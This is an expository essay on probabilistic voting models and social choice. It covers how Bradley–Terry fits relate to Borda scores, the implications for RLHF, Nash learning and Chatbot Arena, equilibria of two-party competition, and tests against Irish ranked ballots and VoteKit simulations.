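Gölz and colleagues mention a 2005 result by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that every rule that awards points for ballot positions gives the maximum likelihood estimate under some noise model. So "most likely to be correct" can't settle which rule to use until the noise model has been justified. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) widened the choice of noise models by showing how to fit random utility models other than Plackett–Luce. It also gave conditions under which the log-likelihood is concave,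 so that a search for the maximum can't get stuck on a lower peak.

If voters share one set of strengths and their errors follow the model, the fitted strengths approach the true ones as votes accumulate. Which pairs the voters compare doesn't matter much, as long as the comparisons connect all the candidates. Comparing a pair less often only makes the estimates less precise.

### With different voters, the fit counts Borda points

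Now let every voter have their own strengths. The equation for the wins still holds, because it describes the fitting procedure and not the voters. Suppose that voters compare every pair equally often. A candidate's share of wins is then proportional to their Borda score. On the other side of the equation, a candidate with fitted strength s has an expected score of

F(s) = Σ s / (s + s_j)

where the sum runs over all candidates, and the candidate's comparison with themselves adds a harmless one half. F is the same function for everybody, and it increases with s. A candidate with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted strength.

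Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the key equation back to Zermelo and list several later rediscoveries, including Bradley and Terry's. The earlier work assumed that the votes came from a Bradley–Terry model, but the proof doesn't need this assumption. The fitted model orders the candidates by Borda score even if the voters are perfectly accurate but have opposite tastes, or if the electorate has a majority cycle.

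That order can differ from the order by average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with summaries of different lengths. With utilities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the example has β = 4 and three equally large groups.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
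| Group 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but it gets 50.3% of the vote against each of the others, so it comes first in the fit. Group 1 prefers the long summary to the medium one three times as strongly as group 3 prefers the medium one to the long one. But group 1's members vote for the long summary with probability 95%, while group 3's vote for the medium one with probability 73%, and group 2 sides with group 3. Halpern and colleagues describe the general tendency as favouring broadly acceptable options over ones with intense support and intense opposition. Some people would call that a virtue of Borda, but it is a different goal from maximising average utility, and someone who fits the model can adopt it without deliberately choosing it.

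### The order can depend on who gets compared with whom

When the alternatives' strengths differ between voters, the choice of which pairs to compare can determine the result, no matter how much data there is. If all voters share one set of strengths, that choice affects only how precisely the model estimates them.

With the three groups in the earlier example of a majority cycle, A gets 55% against B, B gets 55% against C, and C gets 55% against A. If voters compare every pair equally often, A, B and C have the same Borda score and the same fitted strength. If preferences stay the same but voters compare A with C only one tenth as often as they compare the other pairs, the fitted strengths become 1.17 for A, 1 for B and 0.85 for C. A comes first because its loss to C now carries little weight in the data. Making the comparison of A with B rare instead would put B first, and making the comparison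 of B with C rare would put C first.

The order can also change without a cycle. Shirali and colleagues consider two equally large groups. One gives three options log-strengths of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second option has the highest average, 5 against 4.5 for the first. Each comparison pairs two independently drawn options, with the first and second equally likely to be drawn. If the third option makes up 2% of the draws, the second option gets the highest fitted strength. At 4%, the first does, and the switch happens at about 3.7%. Entering one near-copy of the third option, which wins in neither case, would be enough to change the winner.

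To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, treating the answers to each question as candidates and political groups as types of voters. They inferred each group's strengths from how often its members chose each answer. Uneven sampling could change the Borda order for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136 of them. For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to change the order. The results suggest that uneven sampling could change the order for a substantial minority of questions, though not for most. Because the strengths come from a choice model, these results are simulations with realistic disagreement, not observed failures.

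### Why not fit several kinds of voter?

From one anonymous comparison per voter, we learn only average vote shares, as in the previous section, and very different electorates can have the same averages. This is a problem for the obvious remedy, a mixture model, which assumes several types of voter and estimates strengths for each.

At β = 4, candidate A gets 52% against B if every voter prefers A by 0.02 in utility, or if three quarters of the voters prefer A by 0.197 and the other quarter prefer B by the maximum of 1. A has the higher average utility in the first electorate, but B's is higher by 0.10 in the second. We can't distinguish the two electorates from data of this kind, however much we collect. Shirali and colleagues prove that the same obstacle exists for any continuous choice model.

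More candidates help if the number of types is small and known. With m candidates there are m(m − 1)/2 pairwise vote shares. A mixture of two types has 2(m − 1) + 1 unknowns: each type's strengths up to scale, and the relative size of the two types. Four candidates give six shares for seven unknowns, and five give ten shares for nine. This matches a 2022 theorem, reported by Fang and colleagues, that the shares determine a mixture of two types, apart from exceptional cases, when there are at least five candidates and every pair is compared. Real electorates rarely consist of two uniform blocs, though, and assuming the wrong number of types brings the problem back.

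Longer ballots contain much more information. According to the results Fang and colleagues survey, complete rankings of six candidates are usually enough to identify two Plackett–Luce types, and complete rankings of ten can identify up to 24. Even a second answer to the same question can help. If voters in the two electorates above answered twice with independent errors, their answers would agree 50% of the time in the first electorate and 67% in the second.

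Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person in this way, to estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct the fit. They also found an exact method for a more demanding kind of data, in which a panel with one member of each type judges every pair. For a panel with utility gaps g_1, g_2 and so on between A and B, the odds that it unanimously picks A rather than unanimously picking B are

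e^(βg_1) × e^(βg_2) × … = e^(β × the sum of the gaps)

A Bradley–Terry model fitted only to unanimous panels therefore recovers average utility, if the types are equally common. Unanimous panels choose the short summary over the medium one by 2.7 to 1, which is the correct order and the opposite of the ordinary fit's. But only 9% of panels are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every method in a broad class must discard the panels whose members disagree if it is to find the right answer in the limit.

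An experiment tested this on a language model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A scoring model trained the usual way agreed with the true average preference on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous panels agreed on 93.9%. The usual method did quite well here, so the theoretical problem may be modest for many practical comparisons.

### Training language models on comparisons

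The largest use of a single fitted Bradley–Terry model is probably in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model gives every output a score that serves as its log-strength. Developers then adjust the language model to produce outputs with high scores, while a penalty or limit keeps it close to the original model. They usually measure the difference between the two models with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if both give every output the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart.

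The reward model has to score outputs that nobody has compared, so it can't fit a separate strength for each one. Halpern and colleagues report that this can make it contradict a unanimous preference among voters. Suppose the score could depend only on length, and people nearly always preferred a long, thorough answer to two short ones. Because a single number has to fit all the comparisons, the fitted score would increase with length, and the model would rank the longer of the two short answers higher even if everybody preferred the shorter one.

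Near-copies are a problem here too, because a language model can phrase one answer in many ways, and each version counts as another opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs with many similar ones, though someone must decide which outputs count as similar. They also note that many developers replace people's conflicting labels for a pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. The model is then fitted to majority wins, which changes the implicit voting rule from Borda to Copeland.

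Gölz and colleagues set aside the scoring of unseen outputs and ask how much average utility the rest of the procedure can lose. If the trained model can differ from the starting model without limit, RLHF puts all probability on the output with the highest fitted reward. That output is the Borda winner, so Borda's guarantees from the previous section apply. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, gives the same result in their analysis.

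With a limit, the loss can grow exponentially in β. Their proof uses three outputs, and a version with β = 10 looks like this:

| Output | Utility for 99.98% of users | Utility for the other 0.02% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 |

Suppose the data collectors almost always draw c, and draw a and b only once each in every 25,000 draws. Nearly all the information about a and b then comes from their comparisons with c. Both lose almost all of these, but b wins slightly more often (2.5 times in 10,000, against 2.2 for a) because its few supporters are so enthusiastic. So b gets the higher reward, even though users would choose a over b 73% of the time if asked directly.

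This would do no harm if the language model could produce c. But suppose the starting model produces a and b half the time each, and c so rarely that RLHF can't reach it within the limit. RLHF then shifts the model from a to b, and users get about one five-hundredth of the average utility that a would have given. With a larger β, the minority can be smaller and the loss larger. Gölz and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily large even at a fixed β if the data collectors can also choose the pairs in a correlated way, so that some outputs are rarely compared with each other.

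An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback avoids this. It looks for a language model whose outputs win at least half of the time against those of any other model within the same limit, rather than compressing the comparisons into one score per output. This makes it a version of Maximal Lotteries with a restricted set of lotteries. In the example it would choose a, because a beats b. The outputs of the model it finds also win at least half of the time against those of the best allowed model, so the argument with the two straight lines still applies, and the loss stays at L, or about β/2 for large β. Gölz and colleagues prove this for every starting model, every limit and every way of sampling the pairs.

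The example for RLHF needs data that look nothing like the starting model's outputs, and Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. In a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study this question for a variant of RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme rewards. They attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch rather than to RLHF itself. In what they call a representative regime, the worst-case loss is of order β × B, apart from logarithmic factors, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability in the data to its probability under the starting model. With no mismatch, the worst-case loss is of order β, as it is for Nash learning.

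In the example, a and b are 12,500 times more common in the starting model's outputs than in the data, so their logarithmic ratio is about 9.4. The ratio for c is far larger. The two papers are therefore compatible, and the risk depends on where the comparisons come from. The mismatch between the data and the starting model's outputs should be small for developers who ask people to compare outputs of the model they are about to train, but it could be large for those who reuse comparisons of other models' outputs. The second group has a stronger case for using Nash learning.

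### Ranking the language models themselves

Chatbot Arena uses the same fit to produce its leaderboard of language models. As Gölz and colleagues described the site in 2025, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and choose the better one. The site fits one Bradley–Terry model to all the choices and ranks the language models by strength. The language models are the candidates, and each "voter" is a user with a particular prompt. Someone who wants help with code and someone who wants a poem may have opposite preferences between the same two language models, so the assumption of a single true order is doubtful.

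With even sampling, the leaderboard's order is the Borda order, and the top model can have a lower average utility than one below it. But the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, so a model's position can also depend on which models it is compared with, as in the cycle of A, B and C. Gölz and colleagues' result on correlated sampling means that no guarantee in terms of β holds for every sampling scheme. They don't show that the leaderboard is badly wrong, and they leave open whether Copeland or Maximal Lotteries would do better on its data. A direct check would be to weight the existing comparisons so that every pair counts equally, refit the Bradley–Terry model, and see which positions change.

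## Where do two competing parties settle?

The bounds on distortion assume worst-case positions for the candidates. An older line of research uses random voting to predict which positions candidates would choose. In these models, two parties that each want as many votes as possible announce platforms at the same time, and voters then choose between them with some error. An equilibrium is a pair of platforms from which neither party can gain votes by moving alone.

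The benchmark is the median voter theorem, which assumes that policies lie on a single line and that everybody votes without error for the nearer party. Both parties then settle at the median voter's position, because a party anywhere else would lose to a rival at the median.

The theorem doesn't extend to elections with several issues. Duggan (2004), in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, reports Charles Plott's 1967 result that a platform is unbeatable only if the other voters pair off exactly, with the two in each pair wanting to move it in opposite directions. This almost never happens, so there is usually no equilibrium when voters make no errors. Random voting was appealing partly because it might restore one.

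### From the median to the mean

Hinich (1977), in *Equilibrium in spatial voting*, called the median result an artifact of assuming that voters make no errors. Without errors, a small move by one party wins or loses only the voters who were almost indifferent. When voters make errors, the same move slightly changes every voter's probability of supporting that party, with larger changes for voters who care more about it.

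Suppose a party at distance d has strength exp(−βd²), so that a voter's dislike grows with the square of the distance. Both parties are at x, and one of them takes a small step h to the right. A voter at v becomes more likely to support it by about

(β/2) × (v − x) × h

Distant voters therefore react the most. The gains and losses cancel only if the differences v − x add up to zero, which puts x at the mean of the voters' positions.

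With three voters at 0, 1 and 3, the median is 1 and the mean is 1.33. If β = 1 and both parties are at the mean, neither can gain by moving.

Very small voter errors do not move both parties from the median to the mean. The calculation shows only where an equilibrium must be if one exists. At β = 3, a party that moves from the mean of 1.33 to 1 while its rival stays put expects 1.52 of the three votes, so the mean is no longer an equilibrium, and no other position is one either. In this example, the mean stops being an equilibrium at a β of about 2.5.

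Duggan explains that the same thing happens in general when voting is close to error-free, drawing partly on Banks and Duggan's *Probabilistic Voting in the Spatial Model of Elections*. The parties can still randomise over platforms, but as the errors vanish, the probability that they choose platforms near the median approaches 1. The median voter theorem therefore still holds under small errors, contrary to a result Hinich published in 1978.

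### The Nash product

Coughlin and Nitzan (1981), in *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima*, found what the parties maximise when voters follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Let f_i(x) be the strength of platform x for voter i. A party at x with a rival at y expects

V(x, y) = Σ f_i(x) / (f_i(x) + f_i(y))

votes, and a small move changes this at the rate

Σ f_i′(x) × f_i(y) / (f_i(x) + f_i(y))²

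If both parties are at the same platform, f_i(y) equals f_i(x) and the expression simplifies to

(1/4) × Σ f_i′(x)/f_i(x) = (1/4) × Σ (ln f_i)′(x)

At a shared equilibrium inside the policy space, this must be zero. That is also the first-order condition for maximising Σ ln f_i(x), or equivalently the product of all the f_i(x), which economists call the Nash product. The name comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which the parties settle on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. Coughlin and Nitzan presented their theorem as unexpected support for Nash's view.

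One party's gain is the other's loss, and both have the same options and payoffs. So if x is one party's platform in some equilibrium, both parties choosing x is also an equilibrium. It is therefore enough to consider equilibria in which the parties share a platform.

The first-order condition holds at minima as well as maxima, so the theorem needs an assumption about concavity. If every ln f_i is strictly concave (its graph always bends downwards), the sum has a single peak, and only that peak can be an equilibrium. Whether the peak is an equilibrium depends on large moves as well as small ones, as the case of β = 3 shows. Under the stronger condition that each f_i is itself concave, the expected vote is also concave, and neither party gains by moving away from the peak.

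Coughlin and Nitzan's *Directional and local electoral equilibria with probabilistic voting* (1981) does without concavity by asking only that neither party gain from a small move. Even this weaker requirement restricts the curvature, because the second derivative of a party's vote at a shared platform is

(1/4) × Σ (ln f_i)″(x)

If this is positive, a small step in either direction wins votes.

### Powers of distance fail the test

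In the distance model, voter i gives a party at distance d the strength f_i = d^(−θ), so ln f_i = −θ × ln d. On a line, the second derivative of ln f_i is θ/d², which is positive everywhere except at the voter's own position, where the strength is infinite. The logarithm of strength is therefore convex on each side of the voter, whereas the theorem assumes it is concave. Any shared platform that satisfies the first-order condition and isn't exactly at a voter's position is a local minimum of each party's vote.

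For the voters at 0, 1 and 3, the first-order condition is

1/x + 1/(x − 1) + 1/(x − 3) = 0

which gives 3x² − 8x + 3 = 0, with solutions at 0.45 and 2.22. Suppose both parties are at 2.22 and θ = 2, so each expects 1.5 votes. If one party moves, its expected vote changes as follows.

| New position | 1 | 2 | 2.22 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected votes out of 3 | 1.96 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.55 | 1.62 |

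The example does have an equilibrium, with both parties exactly at the median voter's position. A party that moves away is certain to lose the median voter, because its rival is still at distance zero from that voter. Its chance of winning the voter on the far side also falls below 50%, so even with a sure vote from the third voter it expects fewer than the 1.5 votes it would get by staying. This argument works for any three voters at different positions and any θ. But it relies on the model's least realistic feature, that voters never make an error about a party exactly at their own position.

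The exponential form with plain distance in the exponent makes a useful third case.

| Strength | What a shared equilibrium minimises | Equilibrium for voters at 0, 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−βd²) | Sum of squared distances | 1.33, the mean, if β is below about 2.5 |
| exp(−βd) | Sum of distances | 1, the median, for every β |
| d^(−θ) | Product of distances | 1, the median voter's position, for every θ |

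The middle row shows that voter errors alone don't move parties away from the median. Hinich's result also requires distant voters to react more strongly than nearby ones to a small move. Under exp(−βd), all voters react equally, and under d^(−θ), nearby voters react most.

### Larger electorates

When many voters are spread along the line, a single voter's certain support no longer matters, and there may be no gap between voters in which a shared platform could be a minimum. For example, a very large electorate with density e^(−v) for positive v has most voters near 0 and a long tail to the right. Its median is 0.69 and its mean is 1. In the distance model, the only shared platform that satisfies the first-order condition is at 0.37, whatever θ is. Numerical calculation indicates that this platform is an equilibrium at θ = 2.

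The Nash product can therefore predict the outcome even though the concavity assumption fails for every voter. The platform at 0.37 minimises the average logarithm of distance, which gives extra weight to the crowd of voters nearby, so the parties settle short of the median. The average distance from the voters is 8% higher at 0.37 than at the median, where it is lowest.

In a polarised electorate, by contrast, a party can gain by leaving the centre. Suppose half of the voters are at −1, half are at 1, and both parties are in the centre. At θ = 2, a party that moves to 0.5 raises its expected share from 50% to 55%, and one that moves to 1 raises it to 60%. The parties are in equilibrium if they are in opposite camps, but also if they are both in the same camp. Under exp(−βd²), however, the centre is an equilibrium at every β.

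In *Voter Preferences, Polarization, and Electoral Policies*, Kamada and Kojima (2014) obtained a closely related result for two candidates and polarised voters: platforms diverge if and only if voters' utility is sufficiently convex in distance. They consider concave utility arguably justified for economic policy, but suggest that convex utility may suit moral or religious issues better, where a voter far from both candidates sees little difference between them.

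Conevska and Mutlu (2025), in *When Do Voters Stop Caring?*, studied the shape of voters' utility using anonymised ballots from the 2020 US general election, including Californian races between two Democrats. The most conservative voters skipped these races more often than other voters, and liberal voters did the same when both candidates were Republicans. If utility were concave, the voters farthest from both candidates would have cared most about which one won. Conevska and Mutlu conclude that utility is concave close to the voter and convex farther away, like one side of a bell curve. This counts against exp(−βd²), whose logarithm is concave at every distance. The logarithm of d^(−θ) is convex at every distance, so it fits distant voters but not nearby ones.

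The number of issues also affects where parties settle. The logarithm of d^(−θ) curves upwards along the line through the voter and the party, but downwards in every perpendicular direction. With three issues, the downward curvature can outweigh the upward curvature. Suppose six voters are at distance 1 from a centre, one in each direction along three perpendicular axes, and both parties start at the centre. At θ = 2, a party that moves to a voter's position expects only 2.53 of the six votes, and no other move gives it as many as three. It is therefore an equilibrium for both parties to stay at the centre even though no voters are there, which would be impossible on a line.

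All of this assumes that parties maximise expected votes. In *Divide and Diverge*, Bonomi (2024) considers identical parties that value each additional bit of power less than the one before and face random swings in popularity. These parties choose different platforms, because a loyal base insures them against the swings.

### Voters who know that one vote rarely matters

In these models, people vote for whichever party seems better to them, whether or not their vote could affect the result. McKelvey and Patty (2006), in *A theory of voting in large elections*, let voters consider the probability that their vote decides the election. Each voter gets a private random payoff from each option, including abstention, and adds it to the option's expected policy benefit. This benefit is the difference in how much the voter values the two candidates' platforms, multiplied by the probability of deciding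 the election, which depends on how everyone else votes. When all voters choose their best option given the others' behaviour, the result is a quantal response equilibrium.

As the electorate grows, the chance of casting the deciding vote goes to zero, so each vote becomes almost entirely random. But policy still shifts each voter's probabilities slightly, and these shifts add up over the electorate. Because each shift is tiny, it is nearly proportional to the difference in utility between the platforms. The utility model behaves the same way when β is close to 0.

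McKelvey and Patty considered any finite number of candidates, each maximising their expected margin of victory. They proved that, with enough voters, it is an equilibrium for all candidates to adopt the platform with the highest total expected utility. In their 1999 draft, they also show that this equilibrium is unique when there are two candidates. Earlier theorems usually needed either concavity or large errors to rule out profitable big changes of platform, but here a large enough electorate rules them out.

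The draft gives no indication of how many voters are enough. It measures everyone's utility relative to the same distribution of random payoffs, so a voter whose preferences are strong compared with that noise gets more weight in the total. It also requires a common limit on how much any voter's utility can vary between platforms. Utility equal to −ln d violates this condition because it goes to infinity as a platform approaches the voter's position. Utility equal to −d satisfies it if the range of policies is bounded, and the candidates would then all take the position where social cost is lowest.

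Convergence is less certain with more than two parties and voters who ignore their chance of being decisive. In *Multi-Candidate Political Competition and the Industrial Organization of Politics*, Seror and Verdier (2018) use noise that leads to ratio formulas like Luce's, and find a unique equilibrium if voters don't react too strongly to platforms. They also summarise a 2007 result by Norman Schofield that, with Gumbel noise, parties converge to the mean if voters regard them as similar in quality and voters' positions aren't too spread out.

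### What happens if candidates can move?

Goyal and Sarmasarkar's distance model takes candidates' positions as given, so its worst cases can include positions that no vote-maximising candidate would keep.

In the worst case for majority rule at θ = 2, 58.6% of the voters are at 0.707 and the rest are at 0, with B at 0 and W at 1. W could raise its expected vote share from 50% to 58.6% by moving to 0.707. B would then do best to move there too, which would be an equilibrium. The voters' average distance from the winner would be 0.29, compared with 0.41 if B won from its original position and 0.59 if W did.

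Competition would therefore remove the entire loss in this case. The √2 guarantee applies to elections in which candidates can't or won't move, perhaps because of their convictions, party or record.

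## Do real ballots look like this?

Irish elections are a good place to check, because voters rank the candidates and some complete sets of ballots are public. In *Exploring Voting Blocs within the Irish Electorate*, Gormley and Murphy (2007) fitted the Plackett–Luce model to all 29,988 valid ballots from Dublin West in the 2002 general election, where nine candidates competed for three seats.

The simplest version of the model gives each candidate a single strength for the whole electorate. That strength is the candidate's share of first places, and voters who can't have their favourite should divide among the other candidates in proportion to those shares. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is another form of Luce's choice axiom.

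The count provides a test of the model. Under the single transferable vote, a candidate who reaches a quota wins a seat, and their surplus ballots go to the voters' next choices, as do all the ballots of eliminated candidates. Lenihan, of the governing party Fianna Fáil, passed the quota on first-place votes alone, and officials transferred 588 of his ballots, chosen at random. His running mate Doherty-Ryan had 11% of the first-place votes among the six candidates who could still receive votes, but got 53% of the transfers.

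The table compares three such transfers with those predicted from first-place votes. The fifteen-bloc column comes from a richer model that Gormley and Murphy fitted to the same ballots.

| Transfer | One strength per candidate | Fifteen blocs | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenihan to Doherty-Ryan (same party) | 11% | 53% | 53% |
| McDonald to Higgins (both from left-wing parties) | 35% | 56% | 55% |
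| Morrissey to Terry (different parties) | 38% | 35% | 38% |

The percentages leave out ballots with no usable next choice. A few of McDonald's and Morrissey's ballots had reached them from other candidates.

Giving each candidate a single strength clearly fails in the first two rows. It also fails when the model is fitted to whole ballots, because the same strength then has to fit both first places and lower ones. Lenihan's fitted strength is 0.18, although 27% of voters ranked him first, and the Green candidate's is 0.07, although only 3% ranked him first.

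*Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) shows how restrictive a single Plackett–Luce model is. Under the model, pairwise vote shares determine how often each candidate comes first in any larger set of candidates. If half of the voters rank three candidates a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a, every pairwise contest is tied, so the model predicts that b gets a third of the first places, although no voter ranks b first.

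### Blocs of voters

The richer model divides the electorate into blocs, each with its own candidate strengths. Gormley and Murphy chose the number of blocs using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. This gave fifteen blocs for Dublin West, many of them recognisably partisan. In one bloc, with 9% of voters, the two Fianna Fáil candidates have strengths of 0.80 and 0.19, so a voter who puts Lenihan first puts Doherty-Ryan second 95% of the time. They had earlier used Plackett–Luce mixtures to find distinct groups of Irish college applicants.

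The fifteen blocs reproduce the transfers well, even though each bloc obeys Luce's axiom or nearly does. So the simple version's failure could be due almost entirely to disagreement between voters, which the distance model includes from the start.

This is weaker support for the Plackett–Luce model of individual voters than it may seem. A bloc with very unequal strengths produces nearly the same ranking every time, so a mixture with enough blocs could match any collection of ballots. The fifteen-bloc model also has 141 free parameters and was fitted to the same ballots it reproduces. With only one ballot per voter, we can't tell whether an unusual ranking is a mistake or reflects an unusual taste. A stricter test of independence would be to have the same people rank the candidates with and without one of them.

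The number of blocs shouldn't be taken too literally either. When Gormley and Murphy instead judged models by how well they predicted ballots left out of the fit, the model with the most blocs did best every time. They attributed this to overfitting, but overfitting normally makes such predictions worse. Another possible explanation is that tastes vary continuously, with each voter at a separate position.

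A poll from the 1997 presidential election shows the same uncertainty. Gormley and Murphy (2007) found two blocs, one of which made up 40% of respondents and ranked the candidates completely at random. In *A mixture of experts model for rank data* (2008), they let membership depend on age and satisfaction with the government, and found four blocs. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) reports a BIC of 8,491 for the four-bloc model, 8,513 for a three-bloc model without age or government satisfaction, and 8,528 for the best one-bloc model (lower is better here). With 1,083 respondents, that is good evidence for more than one bloc but not for any particular number.

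### Do voters take less care lower down?

Plackett–Luce assumes that voters fill every place with the same care. Gormley and Murphy relaxed this with a model that William Benter developed for horse races, in which the chance of taking place t is proportional to

strength^(α_t)

with α_1 = 1. A value of α_t below 1 brings the candidates' chances closer together, and at 0 the choice is completely random. In the distance model, raising d^(−θ) to this power gives d^(−α_t × θ), so θ would fall from place to place. The table gives the estimates for Dublin West, allowing for fifteen blocs, and what they would mean for a voter with θ = 4 at the top of the ballot.

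| Place on the ballot | α | θ at this place |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Third | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 0.74 | 3.0 |
| Fifth | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| Sixth | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| Seventh | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| Eighth | 0.15 | 0.6 |

The order of two candidates then depends on where on the ballot the voter chooses between them. If A has four times B's strength, the odds that the voter picks A over B are 4 to 1 at first place but only 1.8 to 1 at sixth. Adding candidates the voter likes better than both moves this choice down the ballot and makes it more random, which violates the axiom of independence of other candidates. The results for Plurality and Random Dictator still hold because these rules use only first places. The proofs for Copeland and Borda need one fixed probability for each pair, so they no longer apply as they stand. Plurality Veto relies on last places, where voters seem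 to take the least care.

The decline is less clear in the presidential election, which had only four or five candidates. Plackett–Luce had a better BIC than Benter's model in six of eight polls, and the difference was small in the other two. In the 2008 analysis, every estimated α was at least 0.97. In the exit poll, however, α fell to 0.73, 0.18 and 0 for the second, third and fourth places. Interviewers had encouraged people to rank everybody, so the drop may come from voters ranking candidates they would normally leave off. The estimate also assumes a single bloc, so some of the apparent carelessness could be disagreement among voters.

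Gormley and Murphy preferred these models to Mallows because building a ballot from the top down resembles what voters do. They did not compare how well the two fit the data, so the Irish results don't show that Plackett–Luce describes voters' errors better than Mallows or normal noise would.

### Why is θ so hard to estimate?

Gormley and Murphy also placed Irish voters and candidates as points in a space, and reported that one or two dimensions were enough for both elections. This supports the spatial model, but apparently not the assumption that a candidate's strength is a power of distance. *Analysis of the Formation of the Structure of Social Networks* (2020), which models people who rank one another, uses a strength of exp(−distance) and describes this as similar to Gormley and Murphy's approach.

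Even a model with powers of distance couldn't recover θ from ballots alone. For any positive number c,

d^(−θ) = (d^c)^(−θ/c)

so replacing every distance by its power c and dividing θ by c leaves every probability unchanged. With c = 1/2, distances become their square roots and θ doubles. Square roots of distances still satisfy the triangle inequality, because √(a + b) is never more than √a + √b. An electorate with θ = 2 therefore produces exactly the same ballots as another, equally legitimate electorate with θ = 4.

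The two electorates differ in how bad the candidates are for the voters. Suppose a voter ranks A above B with odds of 4 to 1. B is then 4 times as far away as A at θ = 1, 2 times at θ = 2, 1.41 times at θ = 4 and 1.15 times at θ = 10. So choosing θ means deciding how much worse B is for this voter. For majority rule between two candidates, the guarantee is 1.41 if we measure how bad a candidate is by the original distances with θ = 2, and 1.84 if we use their square roots with θ = 4. Both guarantees are correct for the same ballots, and more ballots won't tell us which measure is right.

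Requiring all points to lie on a line or a plane can narrow the range. For example, if the distances between points on a line are replaced by their square roots, generally no set of points on a line has those new distances. The estimate then depends on that assumption about the space.

A better approach would be to measure positions independently, for example from voters' answers to policy questions and experts' ratings of the parties. The slope of the log-odds against the logarithm of the distance ratio would then estimate θ. Random errors in the measured positions would tend to flatten this slope and make voters look noisier than they are. Researchers would also have to decide how much each issue counts towards distance.

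Existing maps of politicians are not a ready substitute. In *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual models of legislators' votes use Gaussian or quadratic utility functions, which violate the triangle inequality. They propose placing legislators and bills in Euclidean space instead, which would at least provide the kind of distance the theory needs.

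None of these election studies estimates θ, so a value such as θ = 2 is an illustration and not a measurement.

### Simulated elections

Where voters don't yet rank candidates, researchers often generate artificial ballots. The software package VoteKit does this with *blocs* of voters and *slates* of candidates, usually one slate per bloc. A bloc's *cohesion* is the probability that its voters choose its own slate, and other parameters set each candidate's share of support within a slate.

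VoteKit has two versions of Plackett–Luce. The name-based version multiplies each candidate's share of support within their slate by the bloc's cohesion towards that slate, and uses the results as strengths. The slate-based version first fills the ballot with slate labels, using the same probabilities at every place until one slate runs out, and then fills in the names.

Suppose a voter's own party has five equally popular candidates, the other party has four, and cohesion is 93%. The voter ranks all five above the other party's candidates with probability 70% in the slate-based version, but only 46% in the name-based one. In the name-based version, each time the voter picks a candidate from their own party, less strength remains on that side, so the other party becomes more likely to get the next place.

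In both versions, a new candidate takes support from others on the same slate without increasing the slate's total, whereas in the distance model a new candidate adds to the group's combined strength. These simulations therefore can't reproduce the harm that many similar candidates do to Random Dictator and Plurality Veto.

VoteKit also has a generator named after Bradley and Terry, which makes a ranking's probability proportional to the product of its pairwise probabilities. This slightly changes the pairwise probabilities. With strengths of 16, 4 and 1, the generator places the first candidate above the second 82% of the time, whereas the Bradley–Terry formula gives 80%.

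Laird, Malmskog and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Single Transferable Voting for the Colorado House of Representatives*, used the slate-based version to study a possible reform. Colorado elects 65 representatives from single-member districts. The simulation worked like this:

- A random process combined the existing districts into 13 districts with five seats each, and produced 10,000 such maps.
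- Votes in the 2022 attorney general race determined how many Democratic and Republican voters each district had.
- Exit polls suggested a cohesion of 93% for Democrats and 88% for Republicans.
- Nine candidates ran in each district, with each party nominating two more than the number of seats it could expect. Their popularity within each slate was random.
- Each ballot was cut to a random length, based on the 2019 city council election in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

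The average results were much closer to proportional than the actual House.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Seats in proportion to each district's voters | 35.7 | 29.3 |
| The same, adjusted for voters who support the other party | 37.3 | 27.7 |
| Simulated single transferable vote | 38.2 | 26.8 |
| Actual House after the 2022 election | 46 | 19 |

Laird and colleagues attribute the Democrats' advantage over strict proportionality to their higher cohesion. In preliminary tests, equal cohesion gave proportional results, and unequal cohesion helped the more cohesive party. In one extreme test, Republicans won a narrow majority. The advantage therefore comes from an assumption about cohesion. The generator uses a cohesion value based on people's choices in ordinary elections and applies it to every place on a ranked ballot.

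The final simulation used only one generator, so it doesn't show how much the choice of generator mattered. Laird and colleagues chose the slate-based version because they expected voters to put party before candidate. They cite earlier tests by the Data and Democracy Lab, which developed VoteKit. In those tests, four types of generator all gave similar and highly proportional results. The largest deviations came from a generator that reuses historical Cambridge ballots.

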